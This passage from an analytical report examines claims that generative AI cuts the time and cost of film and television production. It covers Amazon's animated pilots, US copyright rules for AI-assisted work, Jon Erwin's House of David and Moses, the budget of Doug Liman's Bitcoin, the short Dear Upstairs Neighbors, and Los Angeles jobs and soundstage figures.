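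Animators can also work quickly without generative AI. The documentary *6 Days to Air* (2011) follows the makers of *South Park* as they write and animate an episode in six days. They rely on a simple visual style, a library of existing characters and an experienced crew working very long hours. A new show has no such library, so the comparison is a little unfair to Amazon's teams, but a short schedule still doesn't prove that AI did most of the work.

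Crew size matters for the same reason. Cheng has mentioned crews of more than 100 on some of the new productions. A pilot made by 100 people in five weeks would take 500 person-weeks, the same as one made by 20 people in 25 weeks. The larger crew would finish 20 weeks earlier without saving any labour. A better test would be to make the same pilot with and without Nara and report the person-weeks and computing bill for each.

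Gutierrez's two months are mostly evidence that Amazon decided quickly. He said he had been developing projects at most of the older studios for years, and projects in development can spend much of their time waiting for executives to read drafts, ask for changes or decide. A studio can shorten that wait without AI by approving projects sooner. Amazon had reason to hurry because it had promised results by May and was about to host a conference.

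AI may still have helped indirectly. A cheap pilot is less risky for an executive to order, and it lets them judge the show from footage instead of a script. That could help creators with unusual ideas. But cheaper pilots would do little to shorten the 24 months that Cheng says a big series takes to produce, because that work begins after the studio has agreed to pay for the series.

### Provenance and copyright

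Cheng's interest in provenance is commercial as well as legal. At the conference he said that Nara's tracking is meant to make content "copyrightable and monetizable", in the words of Creative Tech Orbit. Copyright allows a studio to stop others from copying a show and to charge for its use. For a children's series, those uses include toys, books and clothes, which can be worth more than the series itself.

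In the United States, copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer scientist who had listed his AI system as the only author of a picture. According to the US Copyright Office's January 2025 guidance, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, using AI as a tool does not remove a work's protection. Copyright covers human work that remains perceptible in the output, as well as the creative ways people change, select and arrange the output.

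The Office concluded that prompts alone were not enough with the tools generally available at the time, because a prompt conveys an idea but does not control how the model expresses it. Rewriting the prompt many times does not change that. The Office left open the possibility that future tools could give users enough control. An artist who poses a character's rig has much more control than someone who types a description, so methods like the one used on *Flicker* could strengthen a studio's copyright claim as well as improve the picture.

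One of the Office's examples is particularly relevant to animation. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI model a hand-made drawing and prompts, and the model turned the drawing into a more realistic image. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the result, but not what the model had added.

By the same reasoning, copyright probably protects the singer on Planet Goo if an artist drew her and she is still recognisable in the finished shot. The script, the song and the editing are also human work. A landscape that came from a prompt alone would have no protection, so a rival could copy the landscape but not the episode. Amazon would have a much bigger problem if a model had invented the singer, because copyright might not stop another company from selling dolls of her. Trademark law could still protect her name, and perhaps her appearance, as a brand.

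The owner of an American work normally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing anyone for copying it. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material, unless the amount is trivial, and exclude it from their claim. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave wrong information and the Office would have refused the application had it known. A studio needs to know, possibly years later, which parts of a shot a person made. Sketches, successive versions and records of edits would be good evidence, while a list of prompts would prove much less.

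A provenance record can also help a studio defend itself if another company accuses it of copying. It might show that nobody on the team asked for an existing character or uploaded a picture of one. However, it cannot show what data the developers of an outside video model trained it on. Nara's record also would not prevent a model from producing something too close to another company's character, so people still have to check.

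### Release status

The Decoder reported that all three series were in production at the time of the announcement and that Amazon had set no release date. After Gutierrez withdrew, Amazon said it was still excited about the fund's work. As of early December 2026, neither *Love, Diana Music Hunters* nor *Cupcake & Friends* appears to have premiered or to have a public release date. In late October, *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back* (Barmack, 2026) identified Prime Video's first such series as *Castle Walls*, from the Turkish company Ay Yapım.

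Nara may also be unfinished. It was still in beta in May, and in September Amazon said it was "building a production service" with the same list of connected programs, though it did not use the name Nara.

BuzzFeed's financial difficulties add some uncertainty about *Cupcake & Friends*. BuzzFeed (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue fell 22 per cent from a year earlier, to $36.3 million, and that it lost $11.8 million. Its chairman, Byron Allen, said its main businesses had an unsustainable cost structure and needed immediate restructuring. BuzzFeed might cut back on new shows, or it might be especially keen to keep one that Amazon is paying for.

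Six months without a premiere does not show that Nara is slow, because streaming services need time to dub a children's series into other languages and may hold it back for a school holiday. Even at the five weeks per episode claimed for the pilots, a single crew that started on 27 May would need until mid-May 2027 to finish ten episodes.

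## House of David and The Old Stories: Moses

Amazon's three pilots were cartoons, so they could not show how well generative AI works alongside real actors. Two biblical series that Jon Erwin made for Prime Video are better tests. *House of David* is a fairly conventional drama that uses AI for some of its effects. *The Old Stories: Moses* is a short spin-off that Erwin planned around AI from the start.

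Erwin made Christian films such as *Jesus Revolution* before he started Wonder Project, a studio for what it calls the "faith and values" audience. Wonder Project sells its own subscription channel through Prime Video and has a first-look deal that gives Amazon the first chance to buy its projects.

### AI shots in *House of David*

The first season has eight hour-long episodes and 850 visual effects shots. Erwin said AI contributed to 73 of them, or about 9 per cent, according to UBC Allard's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. The 73 shots include a sequence about the origins of Goliath. The actors performed in front of green screens, and AI supplied a dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*.

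Season two has about five times as many AI shots as season one. Erwin put the number at more than 350 in February 2026, while the Miami Herald reported 400. Many show battles in which AI enlarged the armies to thousands of people. Without a total for that season's effects shots, we cannot tell whether AI's share of the work also rose fivefold.

Erwin's team combined three types of tool, according to his comments in TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI*. An image generator makes a still picture, a video generator animates it, and an upscaling program adds the fine detail that a large television needs. On season one, the tools included Midjourney for images, Runway and Kling for video, and Topaz for upscaling. The artists used them with Unreal Engine, Nuke and Adobe's programs, according to mxdwn.

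Erwin compares the method to puppetry, with a real camera and a real actor as the hand and the digital world around them as the puppet. A crew that can afford a dozen soldiers can film them properly and use AI to add the rest of the army.

### Time and money saved on *House of David*

The most specific claim about time comes from *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, a case study promoting Runway's software. According to the case study, the Goliath sequence took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months, saving about five months. Those numbers don't quite match, since the saving would be four and a half months at most. The saving is also for one sequence, and the season would have come out sooner only if that sequence had been holding up everything else.

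The best cost figure comes from Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of season two. He told the newspaper that each episode cost less than $5 million, although studios had thought the show needed $12 million to $15 million. That would be less than 42 per cent of the lower estimate and less than a third of the higher one, which is within the range Cheng predicts.

However, nobody actually paid the amount the studios estimated, and AI probably explains only part of the difference. The show was already cheap when it used much less AI. Chattaway reported in *Newsbites* that Erwin said the whole first season cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows. Even if the 73 AI shots replaced some of the most expensive effects, other choices, such as where to film and whom to cast, must have done much to keep the budget that low. Erwin has not disclosed the budget of either season.

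The release dates are better evidence for Cheng, who complains that big series take 24 months to produce. Season one started on 27 February 2025, according to Playback's *Prime Video returns to House of David for season two* (2025), and season two started on 5 October, just over seven months later. The writers may well have begun before Amazon renewed the show in March, but a seven-month gap is still very fast for eight hours of costume drama.

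Season three will take much longer. Amazon renewed the series only in July 2026, nine months after season two began, and Wonder Project announced the start of production in September. Most of that delay came before filming, so faster effects could not have shortened it.

The Futon Critic's *Wonder Project and Amazon MGM Studios Begin Production on Season Three* (2026) reported that the crew is also back in Greece. Season one was filmed entirely on location there, and season two moved some scenes to an LED wall in Los Angeles. By September 2026 Erwin had made all of *Moses* in Los Angeles, so he knew he could film there. Wonder Project did not explain the choice in its announcement. Existing sets and an experienced local crew would be good reasons to return, but AI's best-known advocate in television still took his largest production abroad, which is awkward for Cheng's argument.

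### How Erwin filmed *Moses*

*Moses* tells the story of the Exodus in three episodes, with Ben Kingsley as Moses and O-T Fagbenle as Pharaoh. David's father narrates it to a group of children, which ties it to the earlier series, *House of David*.

Disney's *The Mandalorian* made the volume stage famous in 2019, with backgrounds that digital artists had spent months preparing. Erwin's team did much of this work shortly before filming or during the shoot.

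For the parting of the Red Sea, for example, the team wrote text descriptions for video models from Kling AI, a Chinese company, and Luma AI, a Californian one, and tried 18 versions. They generated the water in less than an hour, while conventional effects would have taken weeks, according to the Miami Herald. They then showed a tidal wave on an LED wall around the stage to give Kingsley something to react to.

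Some work took longer. Erwin said his team could create digital assets in three or four days instead of ten weeks, so "near-real time" covers everything from a small change between takes to several days for a complicated setting. Even creating a sea in an hour, which is fast, is expensive if 100 people are waiting.

Generated backgrounds also have a disadvantage, because an ordinary video clip is flat and a large camera move can reveal that. The backgrounds on *The Mandalorian* were three-dimensional scenes, so the software could redraw them as the camera moved, with nearby rocks shifting against distant hills as they would outdoors. A director using a flat clip can keep the camera fairly still or replace the background afterwards, but both reduce the benefit of having it on the wall. Luma does not explain in its announcement of the method how the team dealt with this.

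In front of the wall, the crew built only part of each set. For a hallway in Pharaoh's palace, they put up cardboard columns, which AI covered with intricate carvings. The hallway had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people. It also extended small areas of real sand and rock into a desert.

The *Moses* production team created additional characters with motion capture, which records a performer's movements, usually with cameras that track markers on a suit, and applies them to a digital figure. AI rendered these figures in near-real time, according to TheWrap. Motion capture gives a director more control than a written prompt, because the director can ask the performer to turn sooner or walk more slowly. One performer could also provide the movements for several people in a crowd.

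The footage went to editors and AI artists on the stage floor within minutes. They put together nearly finished sequences and showed them to Erwin and the cast during the shoot. BusinessGhana's *Luma launches AI powered production studio with faith focused Wonder Project* describes software agents from Luma that are meant to help at this stage by changing sets, props and lighting while the creative team works together.

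Erwin did not let AI generate Kingsley's performance, because he thinks faces and their tiny expressions are too intricate. But he used AI to make Kingsley, who was 82, look like a much younger Moses. This kept the acting but altered the face, so Erwin's rule that an actor's face is "always real" has at least one exception.

### One week of shooting

At AI on the Lot, the audience gasped when Erwin said he had prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one. He has said that a project like this would previously have taken six months to prepare.

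However, *Moses* has only three episodes of 18 to 20 minutes each, according to Family Theater's *Wonder Project's ‘The Old Stories* (2026). That makes about an hour in total, or an eighth of a season of *House of David*. At the same pace, a full season would need eight weeks of shooting.

An American network drama typically takes about eight working days to shoot about 42 minutes of story, or just over five minutes a day. If Erwin's week had between five and seven working days, he shot between eight and eleven minutes a day, roughly one and a half to two times as much. That is a real improvement, but the script helped, because the first episode is mostly a single scene. The Bible Artist's review, *The Old Stories*, compares the episode to a short stage drama. Soap operas, which also consist mainly of people talking on indoor sets, shoot even faster without generative AI.

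The shooting week was also a small part of the schedule. Erwin had the idea over Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon greenlit the series before the end of January. He filmed in March, and the first episode came out on 14 May.

Erwin has not said how long post-production took, but the dates allow an estimate. If he finished shooting in the first week of March, the team had almost ten weeks before the premiere. The Bible Artist noted at the time that a public trailer was out by 25 March, so if the shoot was over by then, they had at least seven weeks. Preparation, shooting and finishing therefore took about 11 to 14 weeks together, though the later episodes may have taken a little longer.

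A shorter shoot still saves money. Shooting days are usually the most expensive days of a production, because the stage, the star and the whole crew cost money at the same time. But the number of shooting days doesn't measure how many artists worked before and after them. One actor could shoot a film in a day, and 200 artists could then spend a year finishing it.

Part of the time saving comes from doing stages of production in parallel. Kelly Merryman Hoogstraten, Wonder Project's chief executive, said in TheWrap's *Inside Wonder Project's Plan to Super Serve the 'Faith and Values' Audience* that preparation, shooting and post-production can take 12 weeks each. Done one after another, they take 36 weeks. If a studio could do all three at once, it would finish in 12 weeks with the same amount of work.

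Erwin has not disclosed the budget of *Moses* either. He told the Miami Herald that AI makes it possible to work three to five times faster at less than 30 per cent of the cost. The figure fits Cheng's forecast, but Erwin, like Cheng, gave no baseline.

### What the figure of 600 may count

Erwin's statement that *Moses* employs 600 people in Los Angeles is hard to reconcile with the Miami Herald, which reports a crew of 100. A crew figure normally leaves out actors, extras and artists at outside companies. They could account for some of the other 500 people, but probably not most, because *Moses* is a one-hour show whose palace set held 20 extras.

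The figure of 600 people may refer to *House of David*. According to Chattaway, Erwin said in February, before he had filmed *Moses*, that "we also employed 600 people making the show", referring to the first season of *House of David*. Moore (2026), posting about Erwin's talk on the day he gave it, wrote that "this project employs ~600 people" and attached an earlier post about *House of David*. If Erwin meant that series, many of the 600 were probably in Greece.

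He might also have been counting everyone who worked on either show, or everyone his companies had hired. Six hundred people who each worked for a day would put in only 120 person-weeks, compared with 400 for a crew of 100 who worked all four weeks of preparation and shooting.

### Innovative Dreams, Luma and AWS

In April 2026, after the shoot, Wonder Project and Luma launched a company, Innovative Dreams, to sell the method to others. It does visual effects, post-production and research, and rents out a volume stage in Manhattan Beach, Los Angeles County. It also plans to train filmmakers. Erwin is its chief executive, and Luma (2026) describes it as a standalone business inside Wonder Project's studio division.

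Luma develops the AI tools, including agents for film crews. AWS has invested in Luma and provides the cloud computing for its research and stage tools. The partners have not said how much AWS invested or what it charges.

Amazon commissioned *Moses*, streams it and supplies computing to the people who made it. AWS is also an investor in Luma, so Amazon owns part of the company behind some of the AI. *Moses* also advertised a service that Erwin now sells, so, as with Amazon's own tools, its costs may be lower than an outside studio would pay.

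Hoogstraten said Erwin filmed entirely on a stage in Manhattan Beach, while the Miami Herald places the filming on Amazon's lot in Culver City. Both are in the Los Angeles area, so the difference does not affect the argument about location.

Hoogstraten expects filmmakers to try the new process within the way they already work, rather than move whole films into it straight away. Wonder Project has done this itself, using the technology on location to enhance particular scenes in *House of David* and the film *Young Washington*.

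### Would the shows have existed without AI?

When the newspaper asked Erwin about the extras whom AI crowds displace, he said that "'Moses' would have never been made otherwise" and rejected the comparison with a more expensive version of the show. If he is right, none of the work on *Moses* would have existed without AI.

The argument depends on what Amazon would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. It is fairly plausible for *Moses*. The Bible Artist, which is not especially favorable to the AI, agrees that nobody would have paid for conventional effects, sets and costumes on such a small project. Kingsley was free only briefly, so a slower production might have lost him. But television companies have paid to film this story before, including a conventional 1995 miniseries in which Kingsley played Moses.

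Even if *Moses* would not have been made without AI, Amazon could have spent the money on something else that also employed people. Like Cheng's forecast about jobs, Erwin's argument is strongest if AI raises Amazon's total spending.

The argument is weaker for *House of David*. Erwin says that when he pitched the series, studio executives told him to come up with a smaller idea. This suggests the alternative was a smaller show, with fewer soldiers but still a crew. More than 90 per cent of the first season's effects shots were also made without generative AI. The series was a hit by the time Amazon ordered a second season, so the studio would probably have found a way to continue it. At least some of the AI shots in season two may therefore have replaced work that effects artists would otherwise have done.

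Some of that work would have been done outside Los Angeles. Studios have long sent rotoscoping to lower-wage countries such as India. Rotoscoping is the slow job of tracing around actors frame by frame so that artists can change the background. AI can replace those overseas jobs and still add a few in California.

Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and critic of AI, told Wired that Hollywood already has more workers than jobs, so a tool that does workers' tasks only helps executives who want wider profit margins (quoted in TheWrap). Erwin agrees that jobs are scarce but says high costs and long schedules are to blame because they stop studios from approving shows. Both could be right about different productions.

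### Audiences and reviews

The first season of *House of David* had 22 million viewers in 17 days, reached number one on Prime Video in the United States and had passed 44 million viewers by November 2025, according to Vu Technologies (2025), a supplier on season two. *House of David Renewed for Season Three* (Turano, 2026) reports that Prime Video again put season one's audience at more than 40 million when it renewed the show. Movieguide's *HOUSE OF DAVID Renewed for Season 3* gives the same number for both seasons together, probably by mistake. All of these figures come from companies involved in the show, and a "viewer" may have watched only a few minutes.

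They also come from the season with only 73 AI shots, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to AI. Season two would be a better test, but the main public figure for it is the 500,000 sign-ups that Wonder Project's channel gained in its first three weeks. The channel was offering a seven-day free trial at the time, and Hoogstraten declined to say how many subscribers it has now. The series will end after season three, but not necessarily because viewers lost interest. Erwin and his co-creator, Jon Gunn, say they planned it as a trilogy from the beginning.

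Neither Amazon nor Wonder Project appears to have published viewing figures for *Moses*. Reviews are mixed and come mostly from Christian and other religious outlets, whose readers are the intended audience. Family Theater called the series visually stunning and said the effects blended in seamlessly. Asay, reviewing *The Old Stories*, found Kingsley "utterly believable" at both ages, although he covered only the first episode in detail.

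Joseph Holmes's review of *The Old Stories* for Religion Unplugged was much harsher. He found the AI obvious in too many places. In other scenes he could not tell whether he was watching a real person, and he spent so much time wondering that it distracted him from the acting. Cheng's standard is that viewers should not notice a difference. Holmes's reaction suggests that AI can spoil a scene even when viewers are unsure whether they are seeing it, because once they have spotted one artificial person they start checking the others.

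The most useful reviews are on The Bible Artist, which covered the episodes one at a time. The site carries affiliate links to Wonder Project's channel, so any bias would probably favor the show. Its reviewer was not much bothered by the AI in the first episode, where it was mostly in the background, and thought the burning bush worked well. In the second episode, he or she found the plagues and landscapes acceptable but said the AI people had "an uncanny valley effect".

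The third episode relies heavily on crowds of Israelites and Egyptians, and The Bible Artist considered it the weakest. The reviewer found it hard to care about "obviously fake things happening to a bunch of artificial people". Kingsley's acting seemed weaker too, perhaps because he had so few real people to act with. The writing was also part of the problem, since a 20-minute episode has little time to introduce anyone.

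The reviewer hoped Wonder Project would try again, with more scenes between actors and fewer involving AI crowds. That would probably make a better series, but crowd scenes are where AI most reduced Erwin's need for extras.

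## Budgets outside Amazon: Bitcoin and Dear Upstairs Neighbors

Cheng and Erwin both talk about large savings, but neither has published a budget. Ryan Kavanaugh, who is producing the thriller *Bitcoin*, says AI cut the film's cost from $150 million to $70 million. Connie He, who made the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* with researchers at Google DeepMind, thinks AI probably made her film more expensive.

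### How Liman filmed *Bitcoin*

Doug Liman, the director of *The Bourne Identity*, filmed *Bitcoin* in February and March 2026. Gal Gadot plays a journalist investigating Craig Wright (Casey Affleck), who claimed to have invented the cryptocurrency. A UK court has rejected that claim. The script has about 200 locations, including Antarctica, Antigua and Las Vegas. Liman shot the whole film in 20 days in a former car showroom in West London, according to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck*.

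The producers call the room the "gray box". They lit it evenly and covered it in gray screens, because blue and green ones had given poor results in tests. The construction team built simple stand-ins for things like stairs and platforms, and the actors wore the costumes that will appear in the film.

The production designer, Oliver Scholl, had started on the sets the previous October, using drawings and 3D models. His team fed these into the AI, which generated versions of the sets before the shoot. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, then lit each scene inside the program. After the shoot, AI artists began to add the finished sets and lighting around the actors. Kavanaugh would not say which program they use.

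On *Moses*, Erwin generated the backgrounds before filming, so the actors could see them on a wall. Liman filmed his cast in front of walls marked with Xs and added the backgrounds afterward. With his method, the crew can't see near-finished pictures on the day of filming, which Cheng likes so much, but an expensive cast never has to wait for a background.

The producers describe *Bitcoin* as the first fully generated, studio-quality AI feature, but it is a hybrid production, since the actors are real and the producers say AI will not alter their performances. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* contradicts the claim about performances, reporting that AI will adjust lips, faces and bodies to avoid reshoots. According to Variety India, Gadot said her lawyers spent six months on the AI terms of her contract, an expense that an ordinary film does not have.

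### Where the savings would come from

Most of the savings the producers describe come from the shoot. Nobody travelled to the locations, and the crew did not build full sets and throw them away. The lighting department had little to do, so scenes followed each other more quickly, and the cast was needed for only three weeks.

Some of the work moved to post-production. The film had a shoot crew of 100. If they worked 20 days in five-day weeks, they would have put in about 400 person-weeks. The producers planned 30 weeks of post-production with 55 AI artists. If all 55 work throughout, that is 1,650 person-weeks, about four times the shoot crew's total.

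Even so, the artists' pay probably accounts for only a small part of the budget. Kavanaugh told the AI on the Lot conference that $40 million of the $70 million was below the line, Kay reported. At an invented rate of $5,000 a week, the 55 artists would cost about $8 million. The rest has to cover the crew, the studio, the computing and perhaps developing the method. Kavanaugh declined to break the budget down, according to TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood*. If the budget includes tools that later films will reuse, the next one could be cheaper.

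### The baseline

Cutting the budget from $150 million to $70 million saves 53 per cent. The film would then cost 47 per cent of the conventional price, just inside Cheng's range of a half to almost a fifth.

However, when Kavanaugh spoke to TheWrap on the set in March, he said the conventional budget was "over $300 million". By the end of May, the figure was $150 million. He may have priced all 200 locations the first time and a more realistic version the second time, but that is a guess. Variety India later repeated his claim to have saved more than $200 million, which fits only the larger figure.

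The table shows how much depends on this choice. The last column assumes that the other $30 million of the budget would have been the same without AI.

| Conventional budget | Where the figure comes from | Saving | *Bitcoin*'s cost as a share of it | Cut below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $300 million | Kavanaugh, March 2026 | At least 77% | 23% or less | At least 85% |
| $150 million | Kavanaugh, May 2026 | 53% | 47% | 67% |
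| $90 million | Invented, for a script with fewer locations | 22% | 78% | 33% |

All three rows use the same $70 million cost for *Bitcoin*. With the first baseline, the film is close to Cheng's most optimistic figure. With the second, it is at the cautious end of his range, and with the third, it is outside the range.

Nobody spent $300 million or $150 million on *Bitcoin*, and probably nobody would have. Kavanaugh called the version with 200 real locations "obviously unproducible". A producer without AI would have asked the writer to cut a short scene set in Antarctica, or filmed it in front of a green screen, rather than send a crew there. Kavanaugh also decided very early to use AI, so there was less reason to trim the script, and every location that stayed in it raised the estimate for making the film conventionally.

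Comparisons with other films also make the $300 million look doubtful. TheWrap pointed out that *Jurassic World: Rebirth*, which has dinosaurs, cost $180 million. No Film School found it hard to see how a thriller about a journalist could cost as much as the biggest superhero films, and asked whether the figure was meant to sell the producers' services. Kavanaugh and his partners do have a company to promote, Acme AI & FX, which had 12 projects at various stages by May.

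The comparison of jobs has a similar problem. TheWrap described the size of the cast and crew as fairly normal for an independent feature, although a major blockbuster can employ thousands. If *Bitcoin* replaces a $300 million blockbuster, it also replaces a blockbuster's crew. The number of jobs may be about the same if it replaces an independent film, but then the saving is much smaller than Kavanaugh says.

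Cheng's most optimistic figure looks difficult to reach here, even with a generous baseline of $150 million. A fifth of that is $30 million, which *Bitcoin* already seems to spend, not counting below-the-line costs.

### London and the buyers

Cheng expects AI to make trips to London unnecessary, but Acme, which also has an office in Los Angeles, made *Bitcoin* in London. The company is building a studio in New York and plans others in Vancouver and Spain.

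*Bitcoin* went on sale at the Cannes film market in May. Its sales company, 193, sold the rights for Latin America, Spain and South Africa to Sun Distribution, according to Screen Daily. Several other buyers told Screen Daily that the price was high and that they wanted to see the finished film before making an offer. At the time, Liman was less than a third of the way through his 30 weeks of post-production.

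Distributors often buy independent films before they are finished, based on the script, director and stars, and producers can borrow against those agreements. *Bitcoin* has a well-known director and cast, so the AI may well have contributed to buyers' caution, though a high price is reason enough to wait. If AI makes buyers wait, producers have to find the money elsewhere and pay interest on it for longer, which reduces the saving from using AI.

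*Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck* (Loving, 2026) again gave the film's budget as $70 million on 31 August, when the film was still unreleased. Thirty weeks of work after the shoot would last until about the end of October.

### How He's team made *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a film by former Pixar storyboard artist Connie He, is about Ada, a woman who is kept awake by her noisy neighbours and begins to imagine what they might be doing. As the night goes on, the pictures change from calm, cool colours to wild neon paint. Moving paint is extremely difficult to animate by traditional methods, and the team hoped AI could help.

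He drew the storyboards, and the production designer, Yingzong Xin, designed the characters and painted examples of each style. Google's researchers then fine-tuned the company's video model, Veo, and its image model, Imagen, on this artwork. A few example pictures were enough to teach a model a new style, according to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*.

This made the character look like Ada but did not control how she moved. With only a written prompt, which cannot specify details like the rhythm of sleepy fingers on a keyboard, the tuned video model produced random and often bizarre movements.

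The animators therefore made a rough version of each shot themselves, in either 3D or 2D. The model kept the movement and repainted the picture in the film's style, and the artists could set how closely it followed the rough version. The team reviewed the shots every day and revised them over several rounds, and no finished shot came from a single attempt. The researchers also built tools for changing one part of a picture without altering the rest, for example to add a tuft of hair.

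He told TheWrap that this process probably made the film more expensive than traditional animation. Google was paying animators as well as researchers who were inventing tools as they went along.

Like Kavanaugh's estimate, hers can't be checked against a traditionally made version of the film, because none exists, and she gave no figures. But Google sells access to Veo and would presumably have liked to hear that it saves money, so her remark is more believable than a claim of savings from someone who sells the method.

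It is still a weak argument against Cheng, because He was not trying to save money. She said in No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* that the goal was to find out what the technology could do in animation. Some of the money also went to research that would not have to be repeated. Suppose the tools cost $1 million to develop and save $200,000 on every short. The first film would cost $800,000 more than it would have without them, but the tools would pay for themselves by the fifth.

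The extra money mostly bought the team a look that would have been hard to achieve otherwise. For example, Xin's design requires Ada's bun and the puff of hair at the front to show in her outline at all times and never cover her face. No solid 3D model can do that from every angle, but the tuned version of Veo changed the shape of the hair smoothly as her head turned. The team could also try many versions of an imaginary howling dog, and of the paint around it, without starting again each time.

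### What makes a shot cheap or expensive

The two films differ in how much people do before the model starts, how many attempts a shot takes and how good the result has to be. A simple formula connects them:

cost of a shot = preparation + (number of attempts × cost of each attempt) + repairs

If every attempt has the same chance of being good enough, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance. Suppose a conventional shot costs $3,000. With AI, preparation costs $1,000 and each attempt costs $100, mostly for the time of the artist who checks it. If one attempt in five is good enough, the shot takes five attempts on average and costs $1,500, half the conventional price. If a stricter director accepts only one attempt in 50, the same shot from the same model costs $6,000 on average, twice the conventional price.

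The director can improve the odds by giving the model more to work with, as He did. But if the rough animation raises the cost of preparation to $2,500, the shot costs $3,000 even when one attempt in five succeeds, and AI has saved nothing. (All three examples leave out repairs.) More human preparation means fewer failed attempts but costs more itself, so the total is lowest with a moderate amount. Similarly, *AI in VFX where automation is changing the pipeline*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, says that professional work needs art direction and repeatable results instead of "repeated re-rolling".

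How strict the director has to be depends on the shot. Nobody will see mistakes in an out-of-focus street behind an actor, but people will notice them in a famous face, and *Bitcoin* will have several. Ruimy (2026), in *Doug Liman’s ‘Bitcoin’ Will Have AI-Enhanced Versions of Zuckerberg, Putin*, reported that Kim Jong Un and Eric Trump will also appear. Those shots could easily take far more attempts than a shot of a hotel lobby.

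Standards also tend to rise as the work gets cheaper. McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* quotes a studio executive as saying that when effects cost less, "the movie doesn't get cheaper", because studios spend the savings on making it look better.

### Independent estimates

No audited estimate of what AI saves on a film or series appears to be public for 2025 or 2026. There is also little academic research. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study based on news articles from early 2025 and interviews with people in visual effects, says that AI's implications for the field "remain underexamined".

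The consultancies mostly offer forecasts. McKinsey expects AI to influence about 20 per cent of spending on original content within five years, which doesn't mean that spending will fall by that much. In its other article, studio executives expect efficiency gains of up to 80 to 90 per cent in effects and in making 3D objects. Even if they are right, a film that spends a quarter of its budget on effects would lower its total by only 22.5 per cent with a 90 per cent cut. To halve the budget, a producer also has to save on the shoot, as Kavanaugh says he did.

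During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, the consultancy Bain estimated the saving on a $200 million science-fiction film at $30 million to $40 million, or 15 to 20 per cent. Most of that came from LED walls and game engines. Bain also described a studio that took over a science-fiction script from a rival, replanned it for virtual production and cut the budget by more than 40 per cent.

That is not far below the 53 per cent that Kavanaugh attributes to AI. Part of his saving may likewise come from keeping everybody in one room for 20 days, which a producer can also do with an ordinary green screen. *Bitcoin*'s budget should therefore be compared with that of a green-screen version, but Kavanaugh has not given that figure.

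## Los Angeles production and a tax credit for AI-assisted work

Doug Liman used a single room in London to film a story set in about 200 places. Cheng wants productions like that to film in Los Angeles, which has plenty of empty soundstages and many people looking for work. He also wants a tax incentive to help attract these productions.

### Jobs, shoot days and soundstages

The film and television industry in Los Angeles County averaged 92,454 private payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3 per cent below its 2022 peak and 21.3 per cent below 2019. Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, took these figures from a report that the county published in November. The percentages imply about 145,000 jobs at the peak and 117,000 in 2019, so slightly more than half of the decline since 2022 reversed an unusual boom, and the rest left the industry about 25,000 jobs below its 2019 level.

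FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits in the Los Angeles area, measures filming in shoot days. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) defines a shoot day as one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within 24 hours. FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* reported 19,694 shoot days in 2025, down 16.1 per cent from 2024.

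Los Angeles had 4,171 on-location shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, 4.8 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, put the total nearly 29 per cent below the five-year average, but *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) put the gap at about 38.5 per cent. The two reports may have used different averages.

Shoot days are a poor test of Cheng's prediction. A day with a crew of ten counts the same as a day with a crew of 300, and the figures leave out filming on soundstages. If AI moved work from the streets to soundstages in the same city, shoot days could fall while employment rose.

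Stage occupancy is a better measure. It was roughly 90 per cent between 2016 and 2022, The Real Deal (2026) reported. It averaged 69 per cent in 2023, 63 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to Gerrity (2026), in *Los Angeles Soundstages Stay One-Third Empty as Slump Continues*. But one large owner had leased 97 per cent of its Hollywood studio space in early 2026, according to Commercial Observer's *Hollywood’s Production Slump Hitting L.A. Studio Owners* (2026). Welk (2026), in *Exit, Stage Left*, also described the new blue-screen and LED stages at Television City, a Los Angeles studio complex, as very busy.

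Stage bookings are also an example of more productions bringing less work. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of projects at 17 studio companies rose from 1,225 to 1,287, while their shoot days fell from 8,671 to 7,940, according to FilmLA (2026). The average project fell from 7.1 days to 6.2. The main cause was a drop in scripted television, not AI, but Cheng's faster shoots could have a similar effect. No Film School noted that a show that once needed a stage for six months might now need it for three, which can leave the stage empty between bookings.

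### Why the work declined

Hall reported that the number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. The 2023 strikes by writers and actors stopped most scripted production for months. According to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*, 157 of the scripted titles released in 2024 had filmed in Los Angeles County, down from 228 in 2022. Many of the 2024 releases would have been due to film during the strikes, so that comparison probably exaggerates the lasting decline.

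The county has also lost work to other places. Its share of streaming series fell from 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. Its number of series rose only from about 90 to about 98, while the national total grew by 59 per cent. With its 2019 share, it would have had about 143 in 2025. The loss was worse for cinema films, whose production in the county fell 52 per cent over the same period. The county's report attributes more than three-quarters of that fall to lost market share.

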